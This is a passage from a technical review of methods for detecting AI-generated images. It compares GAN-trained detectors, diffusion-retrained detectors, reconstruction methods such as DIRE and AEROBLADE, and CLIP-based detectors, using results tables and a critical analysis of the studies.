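Ricker and colleagues set each detector's threshold from the real photographs, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their main test used the five GANs and five diffusion models that generate bedrooms, with 10,000 fakes from each model and 10,000 photographs:

| Detector | AUC, GANs | AUC, diffusion | Recall, GANs | Recall, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, more blur and JPEG | 97.4% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 9.0% |
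| Wang, less blur and JPEG | 95.7% | 76.6% | 69.1% | 6.8% |
| Gragnaniello, ProGAN | 100.0% | 91.4% | 99.7% | 25.7% |
| Gragnaniello, StyleGAN2 | 99.9% | 89.4% | 98.9% | 25.1% |
| Five networks | 80.4% | 61.4% | 29.5% | 2.0% |

AUC fell by an average of 15.2 points across the five rows, and recall fell much more. The best detector scored most fakes higher than a typical photograph, but scored only about a quarter of them higher than nearly all photographs.

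Results varied widely between diffusion models. The ProGAN version of the Gragnaniello detector found 42.1% of the images from Latent Diffusion but only 5.2% of those from ADM. It did even worse on versions of ADM that generate cats and horses, with AUCs of 60.2% and 56.1%. Both animals are among the 20 categories in its training set, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot be the main reason for these failures.

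JPEG compression also reduced detection performance more on diffusion images than on GAN images. When Ricker and colleagues compressed the bedroom images at JPEG qualities between 10 and 75, the same detector's AUC fell by an average of 15 points on diffusion images and 1 point on GAN images.

Images from the text-to-image models were harder to detect than those from most of the bedroom models. The detector's recall was 2.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 3.3% on Midjourney v5 and 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Random scores would give a recall of 1% at this setting. The StyleGAN2 version had a recall of 18.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but was no better than the ProGAN version on the other two. The Midjourney figures come from only 300 images.

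### Almost every image labelled real

Two of the studies tested the Wang detector at a fixed threshold. *DE-FAKE* (Sha, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested it on images that Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, GLIDE and DALL-E 2 generated from COCO and Flickr30k captions. Accuracy was 50% for every combination of generator and caption set. The DALL-E 2 images came from an open-source reimplementation trained on different data, so that result is weak evidence about OpenAI's model.

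An accuracy of 50% could mean that the detector guesses, or that it gives every image the same label. Ojha and colleagues separated the two possibilities by reporting real and fake images separately:

| Generator | Photographs labelled real | Fakes labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.0–4.3% |
| ADM | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| GLIDE | 99.6% | 9.1–12.3% |
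| DALL-E mini | 99.6% | 4.9% |

The ranges cover different sampling settings, such as the number of denoising steps. DALL-E mini is a small open-source model that generates an image piece by piece rather than by diffusion. The detector labels almost all images from each of these newer models as real. The version trained with less blur and compression caught more, including 26% of ADM images, but it also mislabelled 6% of the corresponding photographs.

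### The "sink class" explanation

Ojha and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every fake contains traces of ProGAN and no photograph does. The detector can sort the training images perfectly by checking for those traces, so it doesn't need to learn what photographs have in common. "Real" then becomes what the researchers call a sink class, which receives every image without GAN traces, including images with strong traces of a diffusion model.

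A plot of the detector's internal features supports this. It places images close together if the network represents them similarly. ProGAN images form one compact group, while photographs from LSUN and LAION are mixed with Latent Diffusion images in another.

Ojha and colleagues found the same pattern in a different detector, a Spec-type network trained on CycleGAN images, whose spectra contain a distinctive small grid. It detected 100% of StarGAN images, which have a very similar grid, but only 0.2% of ProGAN images and less than 4% of the images from each diffusion model. This suggests that detection depends more on whether an image's traces match those in the training images than on whether a GAN produced it.

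If the detector found nothing relevant in either photographs or diffusion images, it would rank them no better than chance, and the AUC would be about 50%. In tests by Corvi and colleagues, the Wang detector came fairly close to this, with AUCs between 56% and 66% for every diffusion model except DALL-E 2. Its AUC for DALL-E 2 was 85.8%, but resizing and compression lowered it to 44.8%.

Even when Ojha and colleagues chose the best threshold for the Wang detector on each test set, its accuracy on the newer models reached only 60% to 70%. At the best threshold for Latent Diffusion, the detector caught 74.6% of the fakes but also flagged 48.3% of the photographs as fake.

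The Gragnaniello detector does not fit a strict version of the account. It was trained on the same kind of ProGAN images, yet it separated Stable Diffusion images from photographs with an AUC of 93.7%, even after Corvi and colleagues had resized and compressed both classes. It must be detecting some feature that distinguishes most of these images from photographs. Ojha and colleagues did not include this detector in their comparison.

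The two results could both be explained if GAN-like traces vary in strength. On this view, Stable Diffusion images contain weak or partial versions of the patterns in ProGAN images. These patterns raise the score above that of a typical photograph, but seldom as far as 0.5, because the training fakes had much stronger traces. The Gragnaniello detector keeps the full resolution in its first layer, so it could pick up weak patterns that the Wang detector loses.

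Spectral peaks may partly explain the detector's performance. After resizing and compression, its AUC was between 89% and 94% for Stable Diffusion, GLIDE and Latent Diffusion, whose images have clear peaks, and 77% or less for ADM and DALL-E 2, whose peaks are weak. But peaks cannot be the whole explanation, because Ricker and colleagues found almost none in images from DDPM, and the same detector had an AUC of 96.5% on them. GANs and some diffusion models must share other traces.

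Ricker and colleagues also dispute how general the account is, because detectors they retrained on diffusion images recognised GAN images well. They suggest that GAN traces are so prominent that a network trained on GAN images does not learn the subtler traces that GAN and diffusion images share.

### Two different results for Stable Diffusion

The evidence against the strict account depends heavily on one AUC, and two studies disagree about it. For the ProGAN version of the Gragnaniello detector on Stable Diffusion, Corvi and colleagues report about 93% and Ricker and colleagues about 73%. Their tests differed in several ways:

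| | Corvi and colleagues | Ricker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 5,000 from COCO, ImageNet and UCID | 10,000 from LAION-Aesthetics |
| Prompts for the fakes | COCO captions | DiffusionDB, a collection of users' prompts |
| Number of fakes | 1,000 | 10,000 per version |
| Processing | None, then resizing and JPEG for both classes | None; whole images |
| AUC | 92.9%, then 93.7% | 73.2% (v1.1), 72.9% (v1.5), 62.8% (v2.1) |

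File format alone is unlikely to account for the 20-point difference. The first test by Corvi and colleagues compared PNG fakes with JPEG photographs, which could have inflated their AUC, but the AUC did not fall when they gave both classes the same final processing. That processing may not erase every trace of a photograph's earlier compression.

The version of Stable Diffusion probably isn't the reason either. Versions 1.1 and 1.5 gave almost the same AUC, and Corvi and colleagues also used an early version. Images from version 2.1 were harder to detect, so the version does matter for later models.

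The two teams may not have used identical copies of the detector. Corvi and colleagues describe theirs as having intense augmentation, and it reached 98.1% accuracy on StyleGAN2, against 92.2% in the original paper by Gragnaniello and colleagues. Different test photographs could also have caused that gap.

Both teams also tested the Wang detector. Its AUC on Stable Diffusion was 65.9% in one study and between 42% and 53% in the other, depending on the versions of the detector and the generator. Since both detectors did much worse in the second study, the cause is more likely to be the images than one copy of the Gragnaniello detector.

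The real images are the most likely cause. COCO consists mostly of ordinary snapshots. LAION-Aesthetics contains web images that an automatic model rated as attractive, and Ricker and colleagues used only those with scores above 6.5. These probably include many retouched photographs and digital artworks. Smoothing, enlargement and other editing could give them higher fake scores, which would lower the AUC even if the Stable Diffusion images were equally detectable in both studies. In some of these tests the AUC was below 50%, which means the Wang detector tended to give real images higher fake scores than generated ones.

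The prompts may also have contributed. COCO captions describe everyday scenes, whereas people who write their own prompts often ask for paintings and fantasy art, which the detector may score differently from photographic fakes.

The test by Ricker and colleagues was easier for at least one generator, ADM. The Gragnaniello detector had an AUC of 72.1% on their ImageNet version of ADM, against 57.4% in the unprocessed test by Corvi and colleagues. Running the same copy of the detector on each team's Stable Diffusion images with both sets of real images would show how much of the gap comes from the real images and how much from the fakes.

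## Detectors trained on or designed for diffusion images

The simplest way to fix a GAN-trained detector is to retrain it on diffusion images. Three research groups tried this in 2022. Their detectors worked well on images from the generator used in training and closely related ones, but results on other generators varied between groups. Other researchers designed detectors specifically for diffusion images, mostly by testing how accurately a diffusion model can reconstruct the image.

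### Retraining on bedrooms

Ricker and colleagues retrained the Wang detector separately on each of their five GANs and five diffusion models. They chose this detector because its training code was public and it trains fairly quickly. They trained each version on 39,000 bedroom photographs and 39,000 fakes. They also trained three more versions, one each on images from all the GANs, all the diffusion models, and all ten generators together. The tests used 10,000 new photographs and 10,000 new fakes per generator.

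Every version scored almost perfectly on the generator it was trained on, so diffusion images contain traces that this network can learn. The version trained only on ADM also detected more than 90% of the images from each of the other four diffusion models, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Detectors trained on diffusion images generalized to GAN images much better than the reverse. The version trained on all five diffusion models detected 94.3% of GAN images, while the version trained on all five GANs detected 26.3% of diffusion images, up from 9.0% for the original Wang detector. Fine-tuning the original detector instead of retraining it gave similar results. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly overwrites what the network had learned.

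To explain the asymmetry, they looked at how each network represents images internally. The network trained only on diffusion images placed GAN and diffusion images close together, while the networks trained on GAN images alone or on both kinds separated them. This fits Ricker and colleagues' suggestion that prominent GAN traces keep a network from learning the subtler ones that both families share. They also infer that diffusion images contain fewer traces specific to their family, which would make them inherently harder to detect.

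The experiment was an easy test of transfer between diffusion models because all the images had the same subject and size, and DDPM, IDDPM and ADM are successive versions of one design.

The researchers also used damaged images to test a version of the detector that they had fine-tuned on all five diffusion models. Blurring and cropping made almost no difference. JPEG compression at qualities between 10 and 75 lowered the average AUC by only 2.4 points, but average recall fell from almost 100% to 73%, and recall on ADM fell to 47%. Random noise reduced the average AUC to about 71% and recall to 12%.

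Ricker and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the detector failed on noisy images. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, so added noise might interfere with the traces they leave. Alternatively, the detector may have failed because its training data included blurred and compressed images but no noisy ones. Adding noisy images to the training data would help distinguish between these explanations.

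### Retraining on Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion

Corvi and colleagues retrained the Gragnaniello detector on 200,000 Latent Diffusion images from five subject categories. (One sentence of their paper names ADM as the training generator, but the table of results names Latent Diffusion, and the scores fit only that model.) They tested it on resized and compressed images, then tried two ways of improving it. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, both in per cent:

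| Generator | Trained on Latent Diffusion | Averaged with the ProGAN-trained detector | Averaged and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 100 / 99.7 | 100 / 92.5 | 100 / 97.2 |
| Latent Diffusion | 99.9 / 97.1 | 99.8 / 84.9 | 99.8 / 96.4 |
| GLIDE | 96.2 / 62.5 | 95.9 / 52.5 | 95.9 / 89.2 |
| ADM | 81.9 / 52.9 | 80.6 / 50.8 | 80.6 / 70.8 |
| DALL-E 2 | 74.2 / 50.4 | 72.5 / 50.0 | 72.5 / 66.9 |
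| ProGAN | 78.3 / 52.0 | 100 / 90.2 | 100 / 97.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 85.0 / 58.0 | 94.6 / 56.6 | 94.6 / 86.1 |
| Average of 12 generators | 89.2 / 66.9 | 94.1 / 64.5 | 94.1 / 87.8 |

The retrained detector was almost perfect on Stable Diffusion, the direct successor of Latent Diffusion. On GLIDE, it ranked the images well but its threshold was wrong, a problem GAN-trained detectors also have. On DALL-E 2 and ADM, its ranking was considerably worse as well.

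These results do not show the asymmetry that Ricker and colleagues found. The detector trained on Latent Diffusion had an AUC of 78.3% on ProGAN images, while the ProGAN-trained detector had an AUC of 89.4% on Latent Diffusion images with the same resizing and compression.

The choice of training generators may explain the difference. In the bedroom experiment, Latent Diffusion leaves clearer spectral peaks than the other diffusion models, so a detector trained only on its images could come to depend on those peaks, as a GAN-trained detector depends on GAN traces. Processing may also matter, because Corvi and colleagues resized and compressed their test images and Ricker and colleagues did not. Neither study separates these possible causes.

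Sha and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on 20,000 COCO photographs and 20,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated from the photographs' captions. This image-only detector correctly classified 91.3% of new photographs and Stable Diffusion images. Its accuracy was still 87.1% on Latent Diffusion images generated from the captions in Flickr30k, a collection not used in training, but only about 52% on images from the open-source reimplementation of DALL-E 2. Accuracy therefore depended much more on the generator than on the source of the captions.

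They also tested it on 50 real artworks and 50 Stable Diffusion artworks from the internet, and it was 71% accurate. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising because the training images were photographs and imitations of photographs. The 71% figure is also rough, since the test used only 100 images.

### Averaging and calibration

Corvi and colleagues hoped to cover both families by averaging the scores of the ProGAN-trained and Latent Diffusion-trained detectors. The average AUC rose to 94.1%, higher than either detector reached alone, but average accuracy fell slightly, from 66.9% for the Latent Diffusion detector to 64.5%. Averaging can push a correctly detected fake below the threshold. If one detector gives a fake image 0.95 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is 0.48, and the image is classified as real.

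They then calibrated the combined score with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to examples with known labels:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A·s + B))

Here s is the original score and p is the estimated probability that the image is fake. Choosing A and B effectively moves the threshold. The team assumed only two real and two synthetic images were available for each generator, and average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 87.8%.

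Calibration did not change the AUC, because it preserves the order of the scores. That order also limits the accuracy calibration can reach. If real and fake scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy would be about 89% for GLIDE, 73% for ADM and 66% for DALL-E 2. The calibrated accuracies were 89.2%, 70.8% and 66.9%, so a better threshold could add little. Improving the results for DALL-E 2 would require a detector that recognises that model's traces.

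Investigators can easily obtain four images once they know which generator they are dealing with, but for an image of unknown origin, they would not know which examples to use.

### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

Detection by reconstruction relies on a different kind of evidence. A diffusion model can produce only some of all possible images, and its own output should be easier for it to reproduce than a photograph. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, turned this idea into a detector with four steps:

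1. Convert the test image x₀ into noise by running a diffusion model's generating process backwards. This step is called inversion, written I.
2. Run the process forwards from that noise to get a reconstruction of the image. This step is written R.
3. Take the absolute difference at every pixel: DIRE(x₀) = |x₀ − R(I(x₀))|.
4. Give this difference image to a ResNet-50 classifier, trained on the difference images of known photographs and fakes.

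Both directions use DDIM, a version of diffusion that adds no fresh randomness during generation, so a given noise image always produces the same picture. With a_t as the share of the original picture's power remaining at step t, and s_t = √((1 − a_t)/a_t) as the amount of noise relative to the picture, one inversion step is:

x_{t+1}/√a_{t+1} = x_t/√a_t + (s_{t+1} − s_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

The procedure uses the network's noise estimate ε_θ to determine which noise to add. Reconstruction follows the same rule with the noise decreasing. The two directions would cancel exactly if the network made the same estimates both times, but it makes them from slightly different images. Some error therefore remains even for a generated image, especially with the 20 steps that DIRE uses instead of the full 1,000.

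Wang, Bao and colleagues observed that photographs tended to have larger differences than diffusion images, and reported that their classifier also worked on diffusion models it had not trained on. They tested it on eight models that generate bedrooms, and on ADM and Stable Diffusion images of ImageNet subjects. The bedroom set contains 1,000 images from each text-to-image model, all from the prompt "A photo of bedroom", so it is far less varied than the images people request from these models.

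DIRE is slow because it runs the diffusion network 40 times per image. *LaRE²* (2024) reported that this takes more than two seconds on a Tesla V100 graphics processor. The *LaRE²* method needs only one denoising step. It adds known noise to the image's latent code, uses the network to estimate that noise, and treats the error in the estimate as evidence of whether the image was generated.

Other variants change the classifier's input. *FIRE* (2024) looks for the frequency bands that are hardest to reconstruct. FakeInversion gives the classifier the original image, the noise from inversion and the reconstruction together, according to *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026). Researchers were still developing the approach in September 2026, when *RED* ("Reconstruction Evolution Dynamics") appeared.

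### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

For latent diffusion models, it is possible to leave out the diffusion process entirely. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, pass the test image through only the model's autoencoder. With E as the encoder, D as the decoder and d as a measure of distance, the error is:

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

The decoder can produce only a limited range of pixel patterns. A generated image lies within that range because the same decoder made it, so the autoencoder can reproduce it closely. A photograph usually lies outside the range, so the autoencoder returns a similar image instead. This image differs most from the photograph in complicated regions.

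The distance d is LPIPS, which passes both images through an image-recognition network, measures the difference between their internal responses at selected layers, and averages it over the picture. The standard version adds up the results from five layers, but the second layer alone separated photographs from fakes best. Deeper layers, which respond to larger structures, worked less well, so the useful differences are mostly in fine detail.

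Since nobody knows in advance which model made an image, AEROBLADE tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error:

Δ_min(x) = min over i of d(x, D_i(E_i(x)))

An image counts as fake if its error is below the chosen threshold. The method doesn't require training a classifier, and extending it to another model requires only that model's autoencoder.

The main test used 1,000 photographs from LAION-5B and 1,000 images from each of seven text-to-image models. The table gives average precision for four of these models.

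| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 99.1% | 77.7% | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 72.2% | 99.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 55.2% | 62.3% | 99.9% | 85.8% |
| Smallest error of the three | 97.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Detection using the smallest error had an average precision of 99.2% over all seven models. Midjourney's autoencoder is not public, but Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder gave the smallest error for at least 99.5% of the images from each of the three Midjourney versions tested, so those versions may have used the same autoencoder or a very similar one.

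AEROBLADE depends on having an autoencoder close to the one that made the image, which is a serious limitation when a company keeps its model private. The wrong autoencoder can be almost useless, as Kandinsky's was when it scored 55.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 54.3% on version 1.1. AEROBLADE also has no matching autoencoder for models such as ADM and GLIDE, which generate pixels directly.

### Using reconstructions as training images

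In 2024, Chen, Zeng and colleagues presented diffusion reconstruction contrastive training (DRCT), which uses reconstruction to create difficult training examples. As *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) explains, the method pairs a photograph with a version that a diffusion model has rebuilt by adding noise and removing it. The two images show practically the same scene, but only one has gone through a generator.

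A contrastive loss then trains the network to produce similar internal features for images of the same class and dissimilar features for images of different classes. The network cannot separate these pairs by subject matter or composition, so it has to find the traces left by the reconstruction, which may resemble those in fully generated images.

DRCT is a way of training existing detectors and was applied to ConvNeXt and CLIP. It reconstructs images only to make training data, so the trained detector can examine an image directly, without the extra computation DIRE needs.

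The DRCT-2M benchmark accompanies the method. According to *Layer Consistency Matters* (2026), the benchmark's official protocol trains a detector on 236,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tests it on a range of diffusion models. Three of the benchmark's subsets contain reconstructed photographs. Labelling these as fake makes sense for training, but it also teaches the detector to flag an authentic scene that someone has run through a generative model.

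### Taking the difference twice

Reconstruction should become less informative as generators improve. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, explain why by splitting the reconstruction into two parts:

R(x) = Π(x) + δ(x)

The reconstruction of an image x is Π(x) + δ(x), where Π(x) is the closest image to x that the model can produce and δ(x) is the error that the reconstruction process introduces. The difference between the original and its reconstruction is therefore |x − Π(x) − δ(x)|. For a generated image, Π(x) = x, so the difference is |δ(x)|. If the model can produce something very close to a photograph, x − Π(x) is small and δ(x) dominates the difference for the photograph too.

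Their remedy is to reconstruct the image twice. With x′ as the reconstruction of x and x″ as the reconstruction of x′, they compute:

Δ²(x) = |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|

Suppose δ is 10 at some pixel in both reconstructions, and the photograph differs from the closest producible image by 2. The ordinary difference is |2 − 10| = 8 for the photograph and 10 for a generated image, so the process error makes up most of both. The second difference cancels the process error, leaving 8 − 10 = −2 for the photograph, which is the discrepancy of 2 with its sign reversed, and 10 − 10 = 0 for the generated image.

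This works only if δ is nearly the same both times. If δ changed from 10 to 13, the change would be larger than the signal. Qi and colleagues assume that the errors are similar when x and x′ are close, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

They train one classifier on the ordinary difference and another on the second difference, and label an image real only if both classifiers do. DIRE is their main point of comparison:

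| Training images | DIRE | Difference-in-difference |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs and ADM, 40,000 of each | 99.37% | 99.41% |
| LAION photographs and Kandinsky 3, 10,000 of each | 92.96% | 94.55% |
| LAION photographs and SDXL, 10,000 of each | 94.83% | 96.42% |

The paper describes the gains as improvements of 20–30%, which is the share of DIRE's errors that the new method removes. In the second row, for example, the error rate falls from 7.04% to 5.45%, a reduction of about 23%, while accuracy rises by 1.6 percentage points.

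Even this gain may not come entirely from the second difference, because the new method may catch some of the additional fakes by flagging images more leniently. DIRE labels an image fake at a score of 0.5, whereas the new method does so if either classifier reaches 0.29. Qi and colleagues chose 0.29 to match the false-positive rate of a single classifier at 0.5, but lowering the threshold and accepting a positive from either classifier can each only increase the number of flagged images.

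A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the second difference is useful. With a tenth of the LAION training data, a classifier using only the second difference reached 81.5% on bedroom images from the diffusion model PNDM, compared with 67.5% for DIRE. On bedroom images from ADM, it reached only 69.0%, compared with 84.0% for DIRE. ADM was also the model used for reconstruction, so the ordinary difference was already highly informative for those images.

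The photographs in the main tests were JPEGs and the fakes were PNGs, a mismatch that can inflate accuracy. Qi and colleagues also trained their detector on PNG images only. Its average accuracy on images from five recent text-to-image models was then about 94%, compared with almost 100% in the mixed-format tests. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced this to 83.2% for the version trained on Kandinsky 3 and 75.5% for the version trained on SDXL. Qi and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on file formats. It clearly works without the mismatch, but ordinary compression still lowers its accuracy substantially, by 11 and 18 points.

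The second reconstruction also takes time. The method needs 2.46 seconds per image, against 1.35 seconds for DIRE on the same hardware.

### Failures on a broader set of generators

GenImage, a benchmark of about 2.7 million images, combines ImageNet photographs with fakes from eight generators. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, used it to compare detectors that need no fake images for training. AEROBLADE averaged 48.8%, slightly below chance:

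| Generator | AEROBLADE accuracy |
|---|---|
| BigGAN | 58.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 55.1% |
| VQDM | 52.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 52.6% |
| Wukong | 51.4% |
| ADM | 50.7% |
| Midjourney | 40.2% |
| GLIDE | 29.4% |

With equal numbers of photographs and GLIDE images, AEROBLADE's accuracy of 29.4% means that it flagged photographs as fake more often than GLIDE images, by 41 percentage points. GLIDE has no matching autoencoder, which explains why AEROBLADE would miss its images, but a detector that missed all of them and labelled every photograph correctly would still be 50% accurate. The photographs must often have been easier to reconstruct than the GLIDE images. ImageNet photographs are compressed and many are small, so they may contain less of the fine detail that autoencoders have trouble reproducing.

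The Stable Diffusion results are harder to explain, because AEROBLADE's own test gave an average precision of about 98% on versions 1.1 and 1.5. A badly placed threshold could account for much of the gap, since it lowers accuracy but not average precision. The two tests also used photographs from different collections. Qi and colleagues got similarly poor results, with averages between 51.6% and 54.0%, after setting AEROBLADE's threshold from their training data. Their images measured only 256 by 256 pixels, and resizing can remove the detail that the method relies on. AEROBLADE may separate images well under its original conditions, but with a threshold fixed in advance it evidently does not transfer easily to other data.

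DIRE also does much worse on GenImage than in the comparison by Qi and colleagues. *FIND* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from training each detector on one generator at a time and testing it on all eight. Averaged over all combinations, DIRE reached 67.2% and LaRE² 79.1%. The Wang detector, which uses the same kind of network as DIRE but takes the image itself as input, reached 61.7%. Reconstruction therefore seems to help, but by much less than DIRE's near-perfect results elsewhere suggest.

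DIRE did best when the training and test images came from the same generator. In this comparison, DIRE and LaRE² both used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for reconstruction, and both did better on Stable Diffusion than on most other models. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* likewise lists dependence on the reconstructing model and heavy computation as the two main limitations of reconstruction-based detection.

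An ordinary classifier did better than either method. Li, Feng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a more recent type of network than ResNet-50, directly on the images and got an average of 80.6%. The result shows that a better network and suitable training can match the gain from reconstruction with a fraction of the computation. It does not prove that reconstruction is useless, because part of the classifier's advantage came from the stronger network.

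FIND adds strong random noise to copies of the training photographs and labels the copies as fake. This raised a transformer's average from 80.6% to 88.4%. With a ResNet-50, the network that DIRE and LaRE² used, FIND reached 80.1%, only one point above LaRE². FIND takes 0.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 50 for LaRE² and 152 for DIRE.

Li, Feng and colleagues argue that reconstruction error measures how well a limited number of bell curves can describe a set of images. Adding noise with variance σ_n² widens each curve from σ² to σ² + σ_n², which smooths the distribution and makes it easier to describe. They argue that noisy photographs resemble diffusion images in this respect.

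Their experiments partly support this account. Adding noise to fakes instead of photographs lowered accuracy to 75.0%, so extra noisy images do not help by themselves. But the method may work for a simpler reason, similar to the idea behind DRCT. A photograph and its noisy copy show the same scene with opposite labels, so the network cannot rely on the subject. Labeling noisy photographs as fake also risks false alarms on grainy photographs, such as those taken in poor light.

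## Detectors built on pretrained image features, with and without the prompt

A detector can also take its features from an encoder network already trained for another purpose and learn only the boundary between real and fake images. Ojha and colleagues proposed this in 2023 to address the "sink class" problem. They reasoned that features not trained to separate real from fake images would not be biased towards the traces of one generator.

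### Nearest neighbours among CLIP features

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. Ojha and colleagues chose CLIP because it had been trained by matching a huge variety of images with their captions. They used a version that outputs 768 numbers per image and works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which they expected to preserve fine detail. They kept the encoder frozen, so training the detector didn't change the encoder's weights. Later papers call this detector UnivFD.

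The simpler of its two forms stores the features of the 720,000 photographs and ProGAN images that the Wang detector was trained on. It then finds the stored images closest to the test image x:

label x fake if min over i of d(φ(x), φ(f_i)) < min over j of d(φ(x), φ(r_j)), and real otherwise

Here φ gives an image's feature vector, f_i are the stored fakes and r_j the stored photographs. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. In a variant, the image gets the majority label of the k closest stored images.

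For example, suppose that the encoder produced two features instead of 768, and that the test image had the features (0.6, 0.8):

| Stored image | Features | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.960 | 0.040 |
| ProGAN image A | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.936 | 0.064 |
| ProGAN image B | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Photograph B | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.600 | 0.400 |

The closest stored image is a photograph, so the basic rule labels the test image real. Two of the three closest images are fakes, so a majority vote among them changes the label to fake. In the actual tests, the number of neighbours made little difference. Average accuracy over 19 test sets rose from 82.3% with one neighbour to 84.3% with nine.

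The other form replaces the stored images with a single linear layer, which computes p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ(x) + b)). Training changes only the 768 weights in w and the constant b. This form needs much less memory and computation.

Both forms can label a diffusion image fake even if it contains none of the traces specific to ProGAN, as long as its features lie on the same side of the decision boundary as those of the ProGAN images.

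### Results on unseen generators

Ojha and colleagues tested their detectors on eight sets of images from ADM, Latent Diffusion, GLIDE and DALL-E mini. Average accuracy was 84.6% with nine nearest neighbours and 82.0% with the linear layer, compared with 58.6% for the better version of the Wang detector. The Wang detector was far less accurate even with the best threshold for each test set.

The version of the Wang detector trained with more blur and compression had caught at most about 12% of the fakes in any of these test sets. The nine-neighbour rule caught far more, but its recall varied a great deal:

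| Generator | Recall | Photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion, no guidance | 90.2% | 7.6% |
| Latent Diffusion, with guidance | 51.7% | 7.6% |
| GLIDE | 85.7% | 7.6% |
| DALL-E mini | 70.6% | 7.6% |
| ADM | 48.8% | 6.7% |

Guidance is a setting that makes the image follow the prompt more closely. People who generate images with Stable Diffusion normally leave it on, so the 51.7% probably reflects normal use better than the 90.2%. The new method also wrongly flags more photographs than that version of the Wang detector, which flagged less than 1% of them.

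### What the gain depends on

Freezing the encoder was essential. When Ojha and colleagues trained the whole CLIP network on the same ProGAN data, its accuracy on the eight newer test sets fell to about 52%, so the architecture alone cannot explain UnivFD's results.

The encoder's original training also matters. With a linear layer on top, both CLIP encoders that Ojha and colleagues tried did better than two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They suggest this is because CLIP was trained on more varied images, and because matching images to captions requires a fuller description of an image than naming its main object.

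The choice of fake training images mattered much less. A linear layer trained on Latent Diffusion images instead of ProGAN images had a mean average precision of 97.3% on GANs, compared with 60.2% for the Wang detector retrained on the same images. Reducing the training set to a third or a quarter of its size reduced performance only slightly. Nearest-neighbour classification still worked fairly well with only two of the 20 subject categories, whereas the Wang detector had needed more variety.

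Ojha and colleagues also compared the Latent Diffusion images whose features were closest to those of ProGAN images with those whose features were furthest away. The closest ones tended to look less realistic. CLIP's features may therefore partly reflect visible flaws, which would be a problem as generators improve.

### Adding the prompt

Sha and colleagues had already used CLIP for detection in 2022, but their detector took the prompt as well as the image. Generated images should match their prompts more closely than photographs match their captions, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, while a generated image may contain little beyond what its prompt describes.

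They checked this with 2,000 captions from COCO. For each caption, they measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the text and its features for both the original photograph and an image that Stable Diffusion generated from the caption. The generated images were clearly closer to the text than the photographs were.

Their hybrid detector works in three steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder produces features for the image, and its text encoder produces features for the prompt.
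2. The detector joins the two lists into one.
3. A small network with two layers classifies the joined list as real or fake.

This detector is trained on the same images as the image-only detector, each paired with its caption. Since each caption appears once with each label, the label cannot be predicted from the text alone, and the network has to use the image or its relation to the text. If an image has no prompt, the captioning model BLIP generates a caption for it.

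The hybrid detector's largest gain over the image-only detector was on the generator that Sha and colleagues call DALL-E 2, where accuracy rose from about 52% to about 91%. As in the group's other tests, these images came from DALLE2-pytorch, an open reimplementation that produces smaller images than OpenAI's model, so the 91% is not evidence about images from the real DALL-E 2.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the prompt, because the image-only detector was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, while the hybrid detector used CLIP. UnivFD gained about 25 points on unseen generators from CLIP features without any prompt, so CLIP could account for much of the improvement here too. A fair test would train the same small network on CLIP's image features alone. The preprint's ablations vary caption quality and the number of training images, but do not include this test.

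The BLIP captions provide some indirect evidence. BLIP derives its caption from the image, so the caption cannot add information that the image lacks. If the hybrid detector works about as well with BLIP captions as with the true prompts, then knowing the true prompt is not essential. Unfortunately, the preprint's introduction and results disagree on this point:

| Detector and generator | Introduction | Results |
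|---|---|---|
| Image-only, "DALL-E 2" | 55.4% | 52.6% and 52.2% |
| Image-only, GLIDE | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| Hybrid with true prompts, "DALL-E 2" | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Hybrid with true prompts, GLIDE | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Hybrid with BLIP captions, GLIDE | 90.9% | 83.8% |

The hybrid detector has a large lead over the image-only one in both columns. But for GLIDE, BLIP captions are one point better than the true prompts in the introduction and five points worse in the results, so the benefit of using the true prompt instead of a BLIP caption is uncertain and may be small.

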